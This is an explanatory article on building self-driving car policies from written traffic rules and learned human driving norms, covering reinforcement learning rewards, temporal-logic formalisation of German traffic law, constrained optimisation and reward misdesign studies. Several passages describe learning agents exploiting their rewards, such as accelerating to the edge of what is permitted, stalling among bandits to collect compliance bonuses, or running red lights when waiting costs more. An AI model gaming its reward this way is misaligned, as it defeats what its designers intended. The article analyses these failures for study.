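# Combining written rules and learned human norms in autonomous driving policies

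## What norms should a driving policy match?

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses the car's next action many times a second. It is a function that takes in what the car observes and returns an action, such as a target speed. Engineers want the policy to keep people safe, obey traffic law, and drive roughly as other road users expect. Most of those expectations are unwritten, so one line of research builds policies from both explicit rules and recordings of how people drive.

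*HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) uses a junction in the traffic simulator SUMO to test a training method that combines written rules with norms learned from driving data. A car enters from the west and has to leave on the east side. It must give way to a vehicle travelling from north to south and keep to the 50 km/h limit. When the way is clear, it should pull away at a rate that the drivers around it find normal. One crossing takes about 22 seconds, during which the car picks a speed about 220 times.

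### Safety, law and custom

Letting the crossing vehicle pass is primarily a safety rule, since a car that ignores it may hit someone. The 50 km/h limit is a legal rule. In the simulation, the two came from different sources. SUMO, the simulator, moves its vehicles with the Krauss model, a formula that keeps each one as fast as it can go without causing an accident. When the learning car picks a dangerous speed, SUMO carries out the nearest safe one instead. Varys and colleagues had to add the speed limit by hand, because the physics of a junction doesn't determine a limit of 50. Safety and law often agree, as with priority at a junction, but they can differ in thick fog, where driving at 50 is within the posted limit but dangerous, or on a dry, empty road, where driving at 53 breaks the law but endangers hardly anybody. Either kind of rule counts as a written rule for software once people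 have put it into a form that a machine can check.

How quickly a driver pulls away is a social norm, an unwritten expectation about how to drive. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver who wants to change lanes in heavy traffic. The law forbids a collision but leaves it to custom how the driver should get a gap, whether by waiting, edging over or relying on someone's courtesy.

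Custom matters for predictability as well as comfort. Drivers predict one another by assuming usual behaviour, and Wang and colleagues cite traffic psychology research that found following informal norms makes a driver easier to read. Their example of the opposite is a self-driving car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign while the people behind wonder why it does not move. Custom can also conflict with the law. They describe an experienced driver, stuck behind a car waiting to turn left, who crosses a solid white line to pass on the right. They argue that this improves traffic flow, but their drawing of the scene also shows a pedestrian crossing the road, so it is far from obvious that the habit is safe. They add that they are not asking self-driving cars to break traffic regulations.

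Custom can be divided further into what drivers commonly do and what they think drivers ought to do. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has a theory of this distinction, summarized in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Norms in the Wild*. In her terms, keeping to the settled side of the road is a descriptive norm. Everyone gains by doing what the others do, so drivers have enough reason to follow the norm if they expect others to follow it. A social norm, in her stricter sense, also depends on people expecting others to disapprove of, or punish, anyone who breaks it. Taking turns where two lanes merge looks like a social norm in this sense, because each driver would gain a little by pushing in.

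The difference between what drivers do and what they approve of matters when norms are learned from data. A human trajectory, the record of a human-driven vehicle's positions and speeds over time, shows what the driver did but not what anyone thought of it. Claims Journal (2015) reported a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, in which 44 percent of drivers admitted to speeding by 10 mph or more on residential streets in the past month, while 65 percent called it completely unacceptable. Since the figures total 109 percent, at least 9 percent of drivers must have done what they condemned. Asking people what they accept doesn't produce a single norm either. In a survey the foundation published in 2026, most drivers found posted limits appropriate and many also thought 10 mph over the limit acceptable, according to AAA Western and Central New York's *New Research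 Finds Most Drivers Think Speeding is Normal*. A learned norm is a model's estimate of what people do or what they accept in a situation, so learning one always involves a choice between the two, even if nobody makes it deliberately.

### How a policy learns

Many of the policies in this field come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the car is, how fast it is going and where the crossing vehicle is. In each state the policy picks an *action*. Varys and colleagues gave their car eleven actions, of which five raise the speed by set amounts, five lower it and one holds it. The *transition* is the step from that state and action to the next state, and it is usually probabilistic because it depends on what other drivers do. After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a number that the designers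 have defined. In the simulated junction the car receives a reward every two metres, which is larger the faster it has been going, and loses a point at all other steps.

Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward over a whole drive, with later rewards counting for less. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less. Writing r₀, r₁, r₂ for the rewards at successive steps, the quantity to maximise is the *expected discounted return*:

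J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here π is the policy and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring.

In a made-up three-step example, the discount factor γ is 0.9, each step of waiting earns −1 and clearing the junction earns 10. A car that waits for two steps and then crosses earns −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. A car that cuts straight across earns 10 at the first step, so training will favour cutting across. If the other driver fails to brake one time in ten, and the designers set the reward for a collision at −100, the expected return of cutting across falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and training will favour waiting. A safety rule can therefore enter through the reward if the penalty is large enough, but these totals still don't depend on how sharply the car pulls away.

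The discount factor γ also matters, because a car trained with too low a value has little reason to brake now to get a clear run later. At ten decisions a second, a γ of 0.9 reduces a reward one second away to about a third of its value, and a reward at the end of a 22-second crossing to almost nothing. With a γ of 0.99, the reward at the end of the crossing keeps about 11 percent of its value.

Imitation learning fits a policy to human trajectories without a hand-made reward, so that in each recorded situation the policy does roughly what the driver did. Inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, infers from the recordings a reward that would explain them, then trains a policy on that reward.

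Either way, the policy has to be tested, and the two main kinds of test can give opposite results. In an open-loop test, engineers replay a recorded drive and compare the policy's choice at each moment with what the human driver did. The policy's choices don't affect the recording. In a closed-loop test, run in a simulator or on a road, the policy's actions determine what it meets next. Suppose a policy makes ten decisions a second and adds 0.5 km/h too much at each one. In the open-loop test, every comparison starts from the human driver's real speed, so the error never exceeds 0.5 km/h and the policy looks excellent. In the closed-loop test, the errors add up, and after two seconds the car is heading for the crossing vehicle 10 km/h too fast, in a situation that perhaps no recorded driver was ever in.

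Open-loop tests can also be too harsh, since a policy loses marks for pulling away a second later than the recorded driver even when that is a good choice. However, they are easy to run, and the other vehicles in them move as they did in real traffic. A closed-loop simulation needs simulated drivers who respond to the car, so its results are only as reliable as its model of those drivers.

### Three meanings of "value-aligned"

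Researchers call a policy that meets the right norms value-aligned, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that the word *value* alone can refer to what people find desirable or to ethical principles.

A driving policy can match norms in the sense that it does its task while promoting some value of the society it works in, such as safety or fairness. Norms are then a means to that value, and the duty to yield is worth following because it keeps people from being hurt. Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, start from something close to this, an agent that pursues only harmless or beneficial behaviour. They then define a narrower aim, normative alignment, which means behaving as a particular group of people expects. Their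 experiments used text-based games rather than traffic, but the narrower aim applies easily to driving. The difficulty is that expectations differ between groups, so acceleration that passes for normal in one city may seem rude or timid in the next.

A third meaning is resemblance. Varys and colleagues introduce value alignment as the promotion of values, yet the definition they actually test against has two parts. Where at least one action satisfies both the written rules and the learned norms, the policy's trajectories must be statistically indistinguishable from those in the dataset. Where no action satisfies both, the policy must comply with the written rules. (The "human" drivers in their dataset were themselves simulated.)

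These meanings call for different driving at the junction. A car that waits until nothing is in sight and then creeps across at 10 km/h is unlikely to hit the crossing vehicle, and it breaks neither the priority rule nor the speed limit. But hardly anyone drives like that, and whether it is safe overall depends on the driver behind. A car that yields, stays at the 50 km/h limit and accelerates as hard as its tyres allow follows every written rule but will still alarm people. If local drivers usually approach at 54, a car that matches them perfectly does too, and so breaks the limit. Most people would presumably ask for a car that yields, never exceeds the limit and pulls away like everybody else. Among drivers who often speed, however, a good enough statistical test could identify this car as the machine because it never does.

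Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) raised this problem for machines in general in *Why Machine Ethics?*. They discuss a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of a human's action and a machine's, with all identifying details removed. The machine fails if the judge identifies it more often than chance. They note that being indistinguishable from humans might be too low a standard. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raises a more general worry, the naturalistic fallacy, which is the mistake of inferring what ought to be from what is.

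Resemblance to human driving is still an attractive standard because it is easier to measure than "promotes safety", and because other road users can more easily predict a car that moves as cars usually do. It makes sense as a standard for how to pull away, but its value as a standard for whether to yield depends on how good the recorded drivers were.

In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) argue that a car's behaviour should follow the reasons people have for acting, meaning the values, intentions and expectations that justify what they do, rather than start from rules or resemblance to human driving. They interviewed 18 experts about a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger will be on time for an important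 meeting if the car keeps up its speed. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about legal compliance. These priorities fit the way thoughtful drivers talk, but they are much harder to turn into a test than a speed limit is.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

The idea of using rules and data together is older than the driving research. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divides strategies for getting machines to act as if they were moral agents into three kinds: top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 systems with some ethics built in, calls this classification the most influential in the field.

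A top-down designer translates what people already know about right conduct into instructions. At the junction, the designer writes down the priority rule and the speed limit. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that this makes the machine's behaviour predictable, but that people seldom state their knowledge precisely enough for a machine, and some of it can be lost when it is turned into instructions. In reinforcement learning, the top-down approach gives a rule-only agent, which is trained on a task reward and written rules with no human driving data. A bottom-up designer lets the machine learn from examples, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail in cases unlike its training data. In driving, this approach gives a data-only agent, whose only source of norms is recorded driving.

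A bottom-up system can learn from people's moral judgments as well as from recordings of their conduct. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million annotations of moral judgments, which are evidence of what people think is right. A bottom-up driving policy learns from human trajectories, which are evidence of what people do, so it has less direct evidence of the norm than Delphi has.

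A hybrid agent uses both written rules and learned norms. Allen and his co-authors, quoted by Tolmeijer and colleagues, favored combining the two approaches because they "embody different aspects" of a sophisticated moral sensibility. A more practical reason is verification. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) notes that top-down systems are generally easier to verify because engineers have decades of experience in proving things about explicit rules, while the guarantees for purely learned systems are probabilistic and rest on strong assumptions. A team that keeps the duty to yield as a written rule can check that part of the car's policy without understanding the rest.

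*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* objects that such a mixture may be useful for teaching a machine but is not genuine ethical reasoning. This may matter little for a car at a junction, but the objection is stronger when the two sources disagree, because combining them gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Designers have to rank the norms themselves. In their 2006 article, Allen and colleagues asked whether a constraint such as "Obey posted speed limits" should be hard, meaning it can never be broken, or soft, meaning it can be stretched for other goals. This is the question of norm severity, or how binding each norm is and therefore which one gives way. Varys and colleagues make safety and legal rules hard and learned norms soft. The experts who considered the cyclist would have kept safety hard but made the double yellow lines soft, at least sometimes.

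## How are traffic rules written for a learning agent?

Before designers can decide how binding a rule is, they need a version that a computer can check. *No More Traffic Tickets* (2025), a tutorial for lawyers and engineers, argues that a car should have its traffic rules in an explicit, central form. It also argues that developers should use formal methods, which check a system mathematically against its specification, to make sure the car follows the rules. Putting a rule into a form that a computer can check takes more interpretation than one might expect.

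### One sentence of German law

Under the German traffic code, the StVO, a driver behind another vehicle must "as a rule" leave enough room to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated this sentence and others about dual carriageways into logic in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. The sentence doesn't give a distance in metres. The right distance depends on how hard each vehicle can brake, which varies with the road surface, and on how fast the driver behind reacts. "As a rule" suggests that there are exceptions, but the sentence doesn't list any. Esterle and colleagues note that earlier formal versions differ even in which quantities they use to calculate the distance.

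They divide the work into two steps. *Codification* finds the logical skeleton of the rule: a premise that describes when it applies and a conclusion that describes what the car must then do. For the following distance, this gives:

always ( a vehicle is ahead in the lane → the distance to it is safe )

*Concretisation* then ties each phrase to something measurable. "The distance is safe" is a predicate, a statement that is true or false at any given moment, and it needs a calculation behind it. A common one assumes that the vehicle in front brakes to a stop and the follower does the same after a delay:

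required gap = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

Here v is the follower's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, t is the follower's reaction time, and b and c are their respective maximum braking rates. If both travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), both can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower reacts in one second, the required gap is 30 metres. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², the gap is almost 49 metres. The choice of braking figures therefore determines much of what the law requires of the car. Esterle and colleagues mention earlier work that used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a safe-distance predicate. Such a proof holds under its assumptions about braking, which have to come from another source.

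### Always, eventually and until

The word "always" in the formula belongs to linear temporal logic, which adds expressions about time to "and", "or", "not" and "if". "Always A" means that A is true at every moment from now on. "Eventually A" means that A is true at at least one moment from now on. "A until B" means that B becomes true at some point and A is true at every moment before that, as in "the car stays behind the line until the light is green".

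Plain temporal logic has no time limits. A car that must "eventually" return to the right-hand lane has not broken the rule after an hour on the left, because it may still return. Signal temporal logic adds limits such as "eventually, within ten seconds". Its predicates are also inequalities between measured quantities, such as "speed is at most 120 km/h", so it is possible to calculate how far a car is from breaking a rule, as well as whether it has broken it. In their survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider this useful for laws that require something like a "sufficient" distance.

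### Robustness by hand

The signed number that measures this is the robustness of a trajectory. It is positive when the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it. The calculation starts with the predicates and works outwards:

- For "x is at most c", the robustness is c − x. For "x is at least c", it is x − c.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two numbers, and "A or B" the larger.
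- "Always A" takes the smallest value of A over time, and "eventually A" the largest.
- "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of −A and B.

"A until B" combines these. Each moment at which B might come true gets a score, which is the smaller of B's value at that moment and the lowest value of A before it. The value of "A until B" is the highest such score.

Suppose a car drives for four seconds on a motorway with a 120 km/h limit, behind a vehicle that holds 108 km/h. The required gap comes from the formula above, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 8 m/s² for both vehicles.

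| Time (s) | Speed (km/h) | Speed margin (km/h) | Gap (m) | Required gap (m) | Gap margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 115.2 | +4.8 | 50 | 39.75 | +10.25 |
| 1 | 122.4 | −2.4 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 2 | 122.4 | −2.4 | 43 | 50 | −7 |
| 3 | 115.2 | +4.8 | 40 | 39.75 | +0.25 |
| 4 | 108 | +12 | 39 | 30 | +9 |

Both rules begin with "always", so the robustness of each is the lowest number in its margin column, which is −2.4 km/h for the speed limit and −7 metres for the following distance. A formula that joins the rules with "and" would return −7, the lower of the two, but this compares kilometres per hour with metres. Dividing the first margin by the speed limit and the second by the required gap avoids this problem, and gives violations of 2 percent and 14 percent.

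The minimum doesn't reflect how long a violation lasts. If the driver had stayed seven metres too close for another ten minutes, the robustness would still be −7. A driver who spent an hour six metres too close would get a better score, −6. The minimum is also a problem for a learner, because correcting the violation at second 1 doesn't raise the score as long as the violation at second 2 is worse.

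Adding up the margins instead accounts for duration, but the gap margins in the table then total +9.5, because the large gap at the start outweighs the tailgating. The drive looks compliant even though the car was too close at two of the five moments. Adding up only the shortfalls gives −10. This total becomes more negative as violations get larger or longer, and good behaviour at other times can't offset it.

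### Reward term or constraint

A designer can give such a number to a reinforcement learner in two ways. The simpler way is to make it part of the reward. If c is the shortfall at each step, the learner receives the task reward minus w × c, where the weight w sets how heavily breaking the rule is penalized.

The weight w sets how much task return can offset a rule violation, but it doesn't limit violations. Suppose training has to choose between a pushy policy, with an expected task return of 10 and a rule penalty of 2, and a patient one, with a return of 7 and a penalty of 0.5. With w = 1 the pushy policy scores higher, 8 to 6.5, and with w = 3 the patient one does, 5.5 to 4. The switch comes at w = 2. If the designers later double the task reward, it moves to w = 4, so a weight that used to produce lawful driving may stop doing so.

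The alternative is a constraint with a budget. The designers define the expected discounted cost D(π) in the same way as the return J(π), with costs in place of rewards, and set a limit η:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

To solve this, many methods use the Lagrangian form, which turns the limit back into a price but lets training adjust the price:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ(D(π) − η)

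Training raises λ while the policy is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, while the policy is under budget. In the example with a budget of 1, λ rises until it passes 2 and training switches to the patient policy. Nobody has to guess the right weight, and doubling the task reward changes λ but not the budget.

However, the budget limits only the average cost. A car that drives pushily on one trip in three has an average cost of 1 and an average return of 8, so it meets the constraint and beats the patient policy. The average also covers only the traffic that the car trained in, and discounting makes late violations count for less. A budget of zero would rule out the pushy trips, but there may be no policy that meets it if other drivers can force the car into a violation. Neither method can block an illegal action when the car is about to take it, which requires a separate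 filter on the car's actions.

Manas and colleagues describe a similar division in motion planning, where engineers enforce a firm rule as an inequality and add a soft one to the cost function as a penalty. In *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff encoded traffic rules as constraints for a learned policy and tested the method on highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic. Their method needs no explicit model of how the surrounding traffic behaves.

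### Robustness as the reward

In *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Huang, Mair and colleagues used robustness as a reward for driving on German interstates. They wrote three rules in signal temporal logic and started from an actor-critic method, which normally trains two neural networks: an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. They kept the critic, a graph network (a type built to process objects and the links between them), but replaced the actor with a motion planner. The planner works out possible trajectories and picks the one with the best score, using the critic's output as the score.

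A car driving at 130 km/h just before a 100 km/h sign hasn't yet broken the new limit, so its current robustness gives no warning. A critic that has learned what robustness usually follows can rate the approach as bad while the car still has time to brake. The planner produces stable trajectories that engineers can inspect, which is harder to ensure with a neural network as the actor.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 100 highD scenarios, to which they added traffic signs, and compared it with a baseline that does not learn. They report heatmaps, the mean reward and the explained variance, which is the share of the variation in actual returns that the critic's estimates account for, but not violation rates. A high explained variance is evidence that the critic predicts robustness well, but the car could still break rules often, and a mean reward can hide violations, as the +9.5 above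 does. The method was also weak on the rule against driving faster than the traffic to the left. The study makes a reasonable case for the design but gives little evidence of how lawfully the resulting car would drive.

### A budget for risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) requires the car to keep the risk it creates within a budget, a constraint that comes from no traffic code. For each other road user, risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Harm rises with the change in a person's speed, which depends on mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 36 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

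The cost has three parts: the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users, and the worst possible harm. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the car. The collision probability is zero unless the car's planned outline overlaps another road user's expected position, so a very narrow miss adds no risk. The calculation also counts only the riskiest moment of each planned trajectory, so like "always", it ignores how long the risk lasts.

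Li and Okhrin trained their agents in a simulator on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in US cities, and tested them on 75 others. All the agents had the same basic reward, which included 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. One agent had only this reward, another also had the ethical cost as a penalty in its reward, and others had the ethical cost as a constraint. Because risky moments are rare, the full method also uses prioritised replay, which trains the agent on them more often.

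| How the agent treated ethical risk | Budget η | Mean risk to others | Mean risk to the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | none | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Penalty in the reward | none | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Constraint, full method | 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Constraint, full method | 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Constraint, full method | 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Constraint, no prioritised replay | 1.0 | 0.134 | 0.043 |
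| Constraint, no prioritised replay | 0.75 | 0.139 | 0.039 |
| Constraint, no prioritised replay | 0.6 | 0.165 | 0.049 |

With the full method, a tighter budget lowered the risk to others, and not at the expense of the people inside the car. But most of the improvement over the basic agent came from including the ethical cost at all, since the penalty alone cut the risk to others by 60 percent. Without prioritised replay, the constraint did about as well as the penalty, and slightly worse at the tightest budget. The results also vary a lot between scenarios. The best agent's risk to others has a standard deviation of 0.074, which is larger than the mean. The comparison included only one version of the ethical penalty, so a heavier weight might have closed some of the gap.

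The Lagrangian form also does not guarantee that a trained policy will stay within its budget. In training runs with a budget of 1, only the full method settled within the limit. The versions without prioritised replay, or without a network that remembers earlier moments, exceeded it, although they were solving the same constrained problem.

In one test scenario, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The agent without the ethical cost tried to overtake and left the cyclist very little room, while the agent using the full method stayed behind. The scenario involved no rule about cyclists, and the ethical cost gave cyclists no special weight.

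### Vague words and exceptions

A rule that states a number, such as a speed limit, is easy to formalize. Other rules are vaguer. The German code allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle being passed. Courts have settled on a difference of 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues, who found no other figure, used it for cars as well. They found no usable threshold for "dense traffic", which suspends several rules, so they had to define it as a certain number of vehicles within a certain radius. They also weakened the duty to move back to the right as soon as possible after overtaking. Their version only forbids moving back before it is safe, so a car that never moved back would satisfy it.

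Exceptions go into the premise with a "not" in front. The ban on passing on the right has exceptions for dense traffic, for acceleration lanes and for lanes that leave the main carriageway, among others. So the formula becomes roughly:

always ( on the right, and not in dense traffic, and not in an acceleration lane, … → no faster than the traffic on the left )

This works as long as the law makes clear which rule is the exception. On German motorways, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over joining traffic. But where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one by one. Esterle and colleagues point out that these two rules contradict each other, because the code never makes the second an exception to the first, and suggest that lawmakers clarify the code. Other exceptions lie outside traffic law. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by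 Provable Normative Compliance*, gives the example of a parent who breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital but deserves no punishment.

### Duties that follow a breach

Some duties, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations, begin only after a driver has done something wrong. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if the cabinet isn't full, ought to place an order. On the road, a driver should not enter a junction without room to leave it, but one who has done so should clear it as soon as possible.

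Temporal logic handles this badly, because joining the two duties with "and" gives a formula that is false as soon as the car enters the blocked junction, whether it then clears the junction or stays there. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argues more broadly that temporal logic is good at describing sequences of events but may be unsuited to expressing obligations. "Always A" is a statement about what happens, while an obligation remains in force even when people ignore it.

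Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, avoid this problem by giving each duty its own formula and its own penalty. They tested this in a grid game in which a merchant collects wood and ore, carries them to a market and may run into bandits. In one version, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to hand over its goods during an attack. The trained merchant had to go through the first dangerous area, where it gave up its goods, but it avoided the second area when it could. An exception to a duty returns the points lost. The merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had none, so it took wood exactly once.

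Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations because rewarding compliance can make an agent stall. An "if" rule counts as satisfied whenever its premise is false, so an agent rewarded for compliance earns the bonus at every step at which it isn't breaking the rule. In a small version of the game, the merchant got 50 points for each resource it extracted and 100 for each one it delivered, and a norm forbade taking wood. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus had to exceed 103.1 to make leaving the wood alone worthwhile. But it also had to stay below 60.0, or the merchant did better by remaining among the bandits and collecting bonuses while it failed to escape, so no bonus could work. A car rewarded for every moment of safe following distance would have a similar reason to stay parked, because the rule would count as satisfied whenever there was no vehicle ahead.

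The penalties in the merchant game came from trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) treat each norm as a separate objective and calculate the penalties from a priority order over the norms, much like the ranking of traffic rules in driving rulebooks. They also prove that a policy that is optimal for every norm at once minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each. Such a policy exists only where the norms never conflict, so they need the priority order.

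A strict order also has a drawback: if every useful action carries even a slight risk of breaking the top norm, the agent may ignore all the lower norms and its task as well. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) describe this problem in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, which applies the method to neural networks and the arcade game *Pac-Man*. They therefore allow a large improvement on a lower norm to outweigh a very small loss on a higher one. None of these experiments involved driving, but the problem would be hard to avoid there. A car that ranked avoiding collisions strictly above everything else would rarely have a good reason to drive, since any trip carries some risk of a collision.

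## Why does an agent given only rules drive unlike people?

Even if designers write the rules well and find weights that let the car leave its parking space, a rule-only agent may still drive in ways that people find strange. This is because the rules shape some parts of its driving and the rewards shape others.

Written rules sort actions into permitted and forbidden ones. In the method of Varys and colleagues, the rules are a function that maps each state to the set of permitted actions. Such rules don't rank the actions within the set, so the task reward has to do that. Training then searches for the highest-ranked action. If the reward rises steadily with some quantity, such as speed, this action lies at the edge of the permitted set, just short of a violation.

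### Pulling away as hard as possible

Suppose a car is standing at a junction in a 50 km/h zone, and no rule forbids any acceleration up to 5 m/s², the most its motor can manage. The agent loses one point for every second it takes to cover the next 100 metres. If the car accelerates at a rate a until it reaches the speed limit v and then holds that speed, the time it needs to cover the distance d is:

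time = d/v + v/(2a)

This gives 11.8 seconds at 1.5 m/s², 10.0 seconds at 2.5 m/s² and 8.6 seconds at 5 m/s². Faster acceleration always shortens the trip, so the best policy is to pull away at 5 m/s² and reach 50 km/h in under three seconds. Few drivers would press their passengers into the seats to save 1.4 seconds compared with 2.5 m/s². But nothing in the reward offsets the time saved, so the agent would accelerate this hard even to save a hundredth of a second. This happens even if the reward doesn't include time or speed, because discounting already favours an early arrival.

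A driver who is content to cover the distance in 12 seconds can choose any acceleration from about 1.45 m/s² upwards. That leaves room for habit, comfort and consideration for the car behind. This approach, known as satisficing, is probably closer to how most people drive. Varys and colleagues describe a similar change of aim in AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar had to spend a minimum time "looking at" places on the map, as a human player does, so the aim was to perform well enough and fairly, rather than as well as possible.

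Rewarding the agent only for arriving within 12 seconds would not make it drive like a person, though, because every acceleration above 1.45 m/s² would receive the same reward and training could settle on any of them. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that an agent trained just to reach its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. A rule-only agent therefore tends to go to extremes when the reward favours some behaviours over others, and can behave arbitrarily when they all receive the same reward.

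### Adding more rules and rewards

The obvious reply is to write another rule. A ban on accelerating above 3 m/s² moves the edge of the permitted set, and the best policy becomes to pull away at exactly 3 m/s² every time. A gradual penalty works better. If the agent also loses c points for each m/s² of acceleration, its total is highest at:

a = √(v/(2c))

With c = 1.1, the car pulls away at 2.5 m/s², which few people would mind. With a quarter of that penalty, it pulls away at 5 m/s² again. So a reward term can produce ordinary acceleration, but the designers need to know what ordinary acceleration is, and it presumably varies with the street, the weather and the traffic. They can take the figure from recordings of human drivers, in which case the agent no longer relies on rules alone, or they can adjust c until the driving looks right.

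Researchers usually seem to design driving rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the agent drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues point out that this can fit the reward to one training set-up, with unknown effects elsewhere.

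They also found that at least 13 of the 19 rewards gave points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, rather than for good outcomes. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Leaving something out of a reward can be as harmful as including the wrong thing. In their example, a reward that counts progress but ignores the passengers' experience may teach the car to accelerate hard and jerkily.

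Nine of the papers gave enough detail for Knox and colleagues to compare the total reward for crashing halfway to the destination with the total for never leaving the parking space. In seven of the nine, the crash had the higher total.

They then worked out how much crash risk each reward would accept before staying parked became the better choice. If a successful trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and staying parked earns nothing, driving is worthwhile as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in eleven. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is not the right standard.)

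*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards apart from these manual checks, some of which it describes as hard to carry out. Nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages undesirable behavior in every traffic situation.

### What GIGAFLOW achieved

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a driving policy can learn from rewards without human data. It describes a policy trained in GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, through self-play, in which one neural network controls every road user and learns from all of their experience. The simulated vehicles drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the training used no human trajectories.

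The resulting policy beat the best earlier results on three closed-loop benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although the earlier systems each specialised in one benchmark. On Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of those collisions to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In a longer test with 50 copies of the policy sharing the roads, each car averaged 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents.

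All of this took place in simulation, with little of the difficulty of recognising objects from camera images. The 3 million kilometres also come from traffic in which every driver was the same policy, set to prioritise safety. Such traffic can make a policy look better than it is. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested a different self-play policy, trained with a simpler reward, in crowded scenarios. It scored 59 out of 100 among cars driven by the same kind of policy, but 37 among replayed human drivers, who could not react to it.

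GIGAFLOW also needed a good deal of design. Its reward has nine terms, covering goals, collisions, leaving the road, comfort, lane position, forward movement, reversing, red lights and elapsed time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward "minimalistic", while Cornelisse and colleagues cite its nine tuned terms as an example of laborious reward design. The two papers share an author, Eugene Vinitsky. The training randomised most of the weights for each simulated driver and gave them to the network as an input. This let one policy drive cautiously or recklessly, but someone still had to choose the weights for the tests.

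Red lights also required a change to the simulated world. The largest penalty for crossing on red was 1 point, each goal earned 1 point, and future rewards were discounted by a factor of 0.999 per 0.3-second step. If four goals lie just beyond a light, waiting ten seconds reduces their discounted value by about 0.13 points, which is less than that penalty, but waiting two minutes reduces it by 1.3 points, so the agent scores higher by running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds in training, and found that the trained policy also waited at the much longer lights in the benchmarks.

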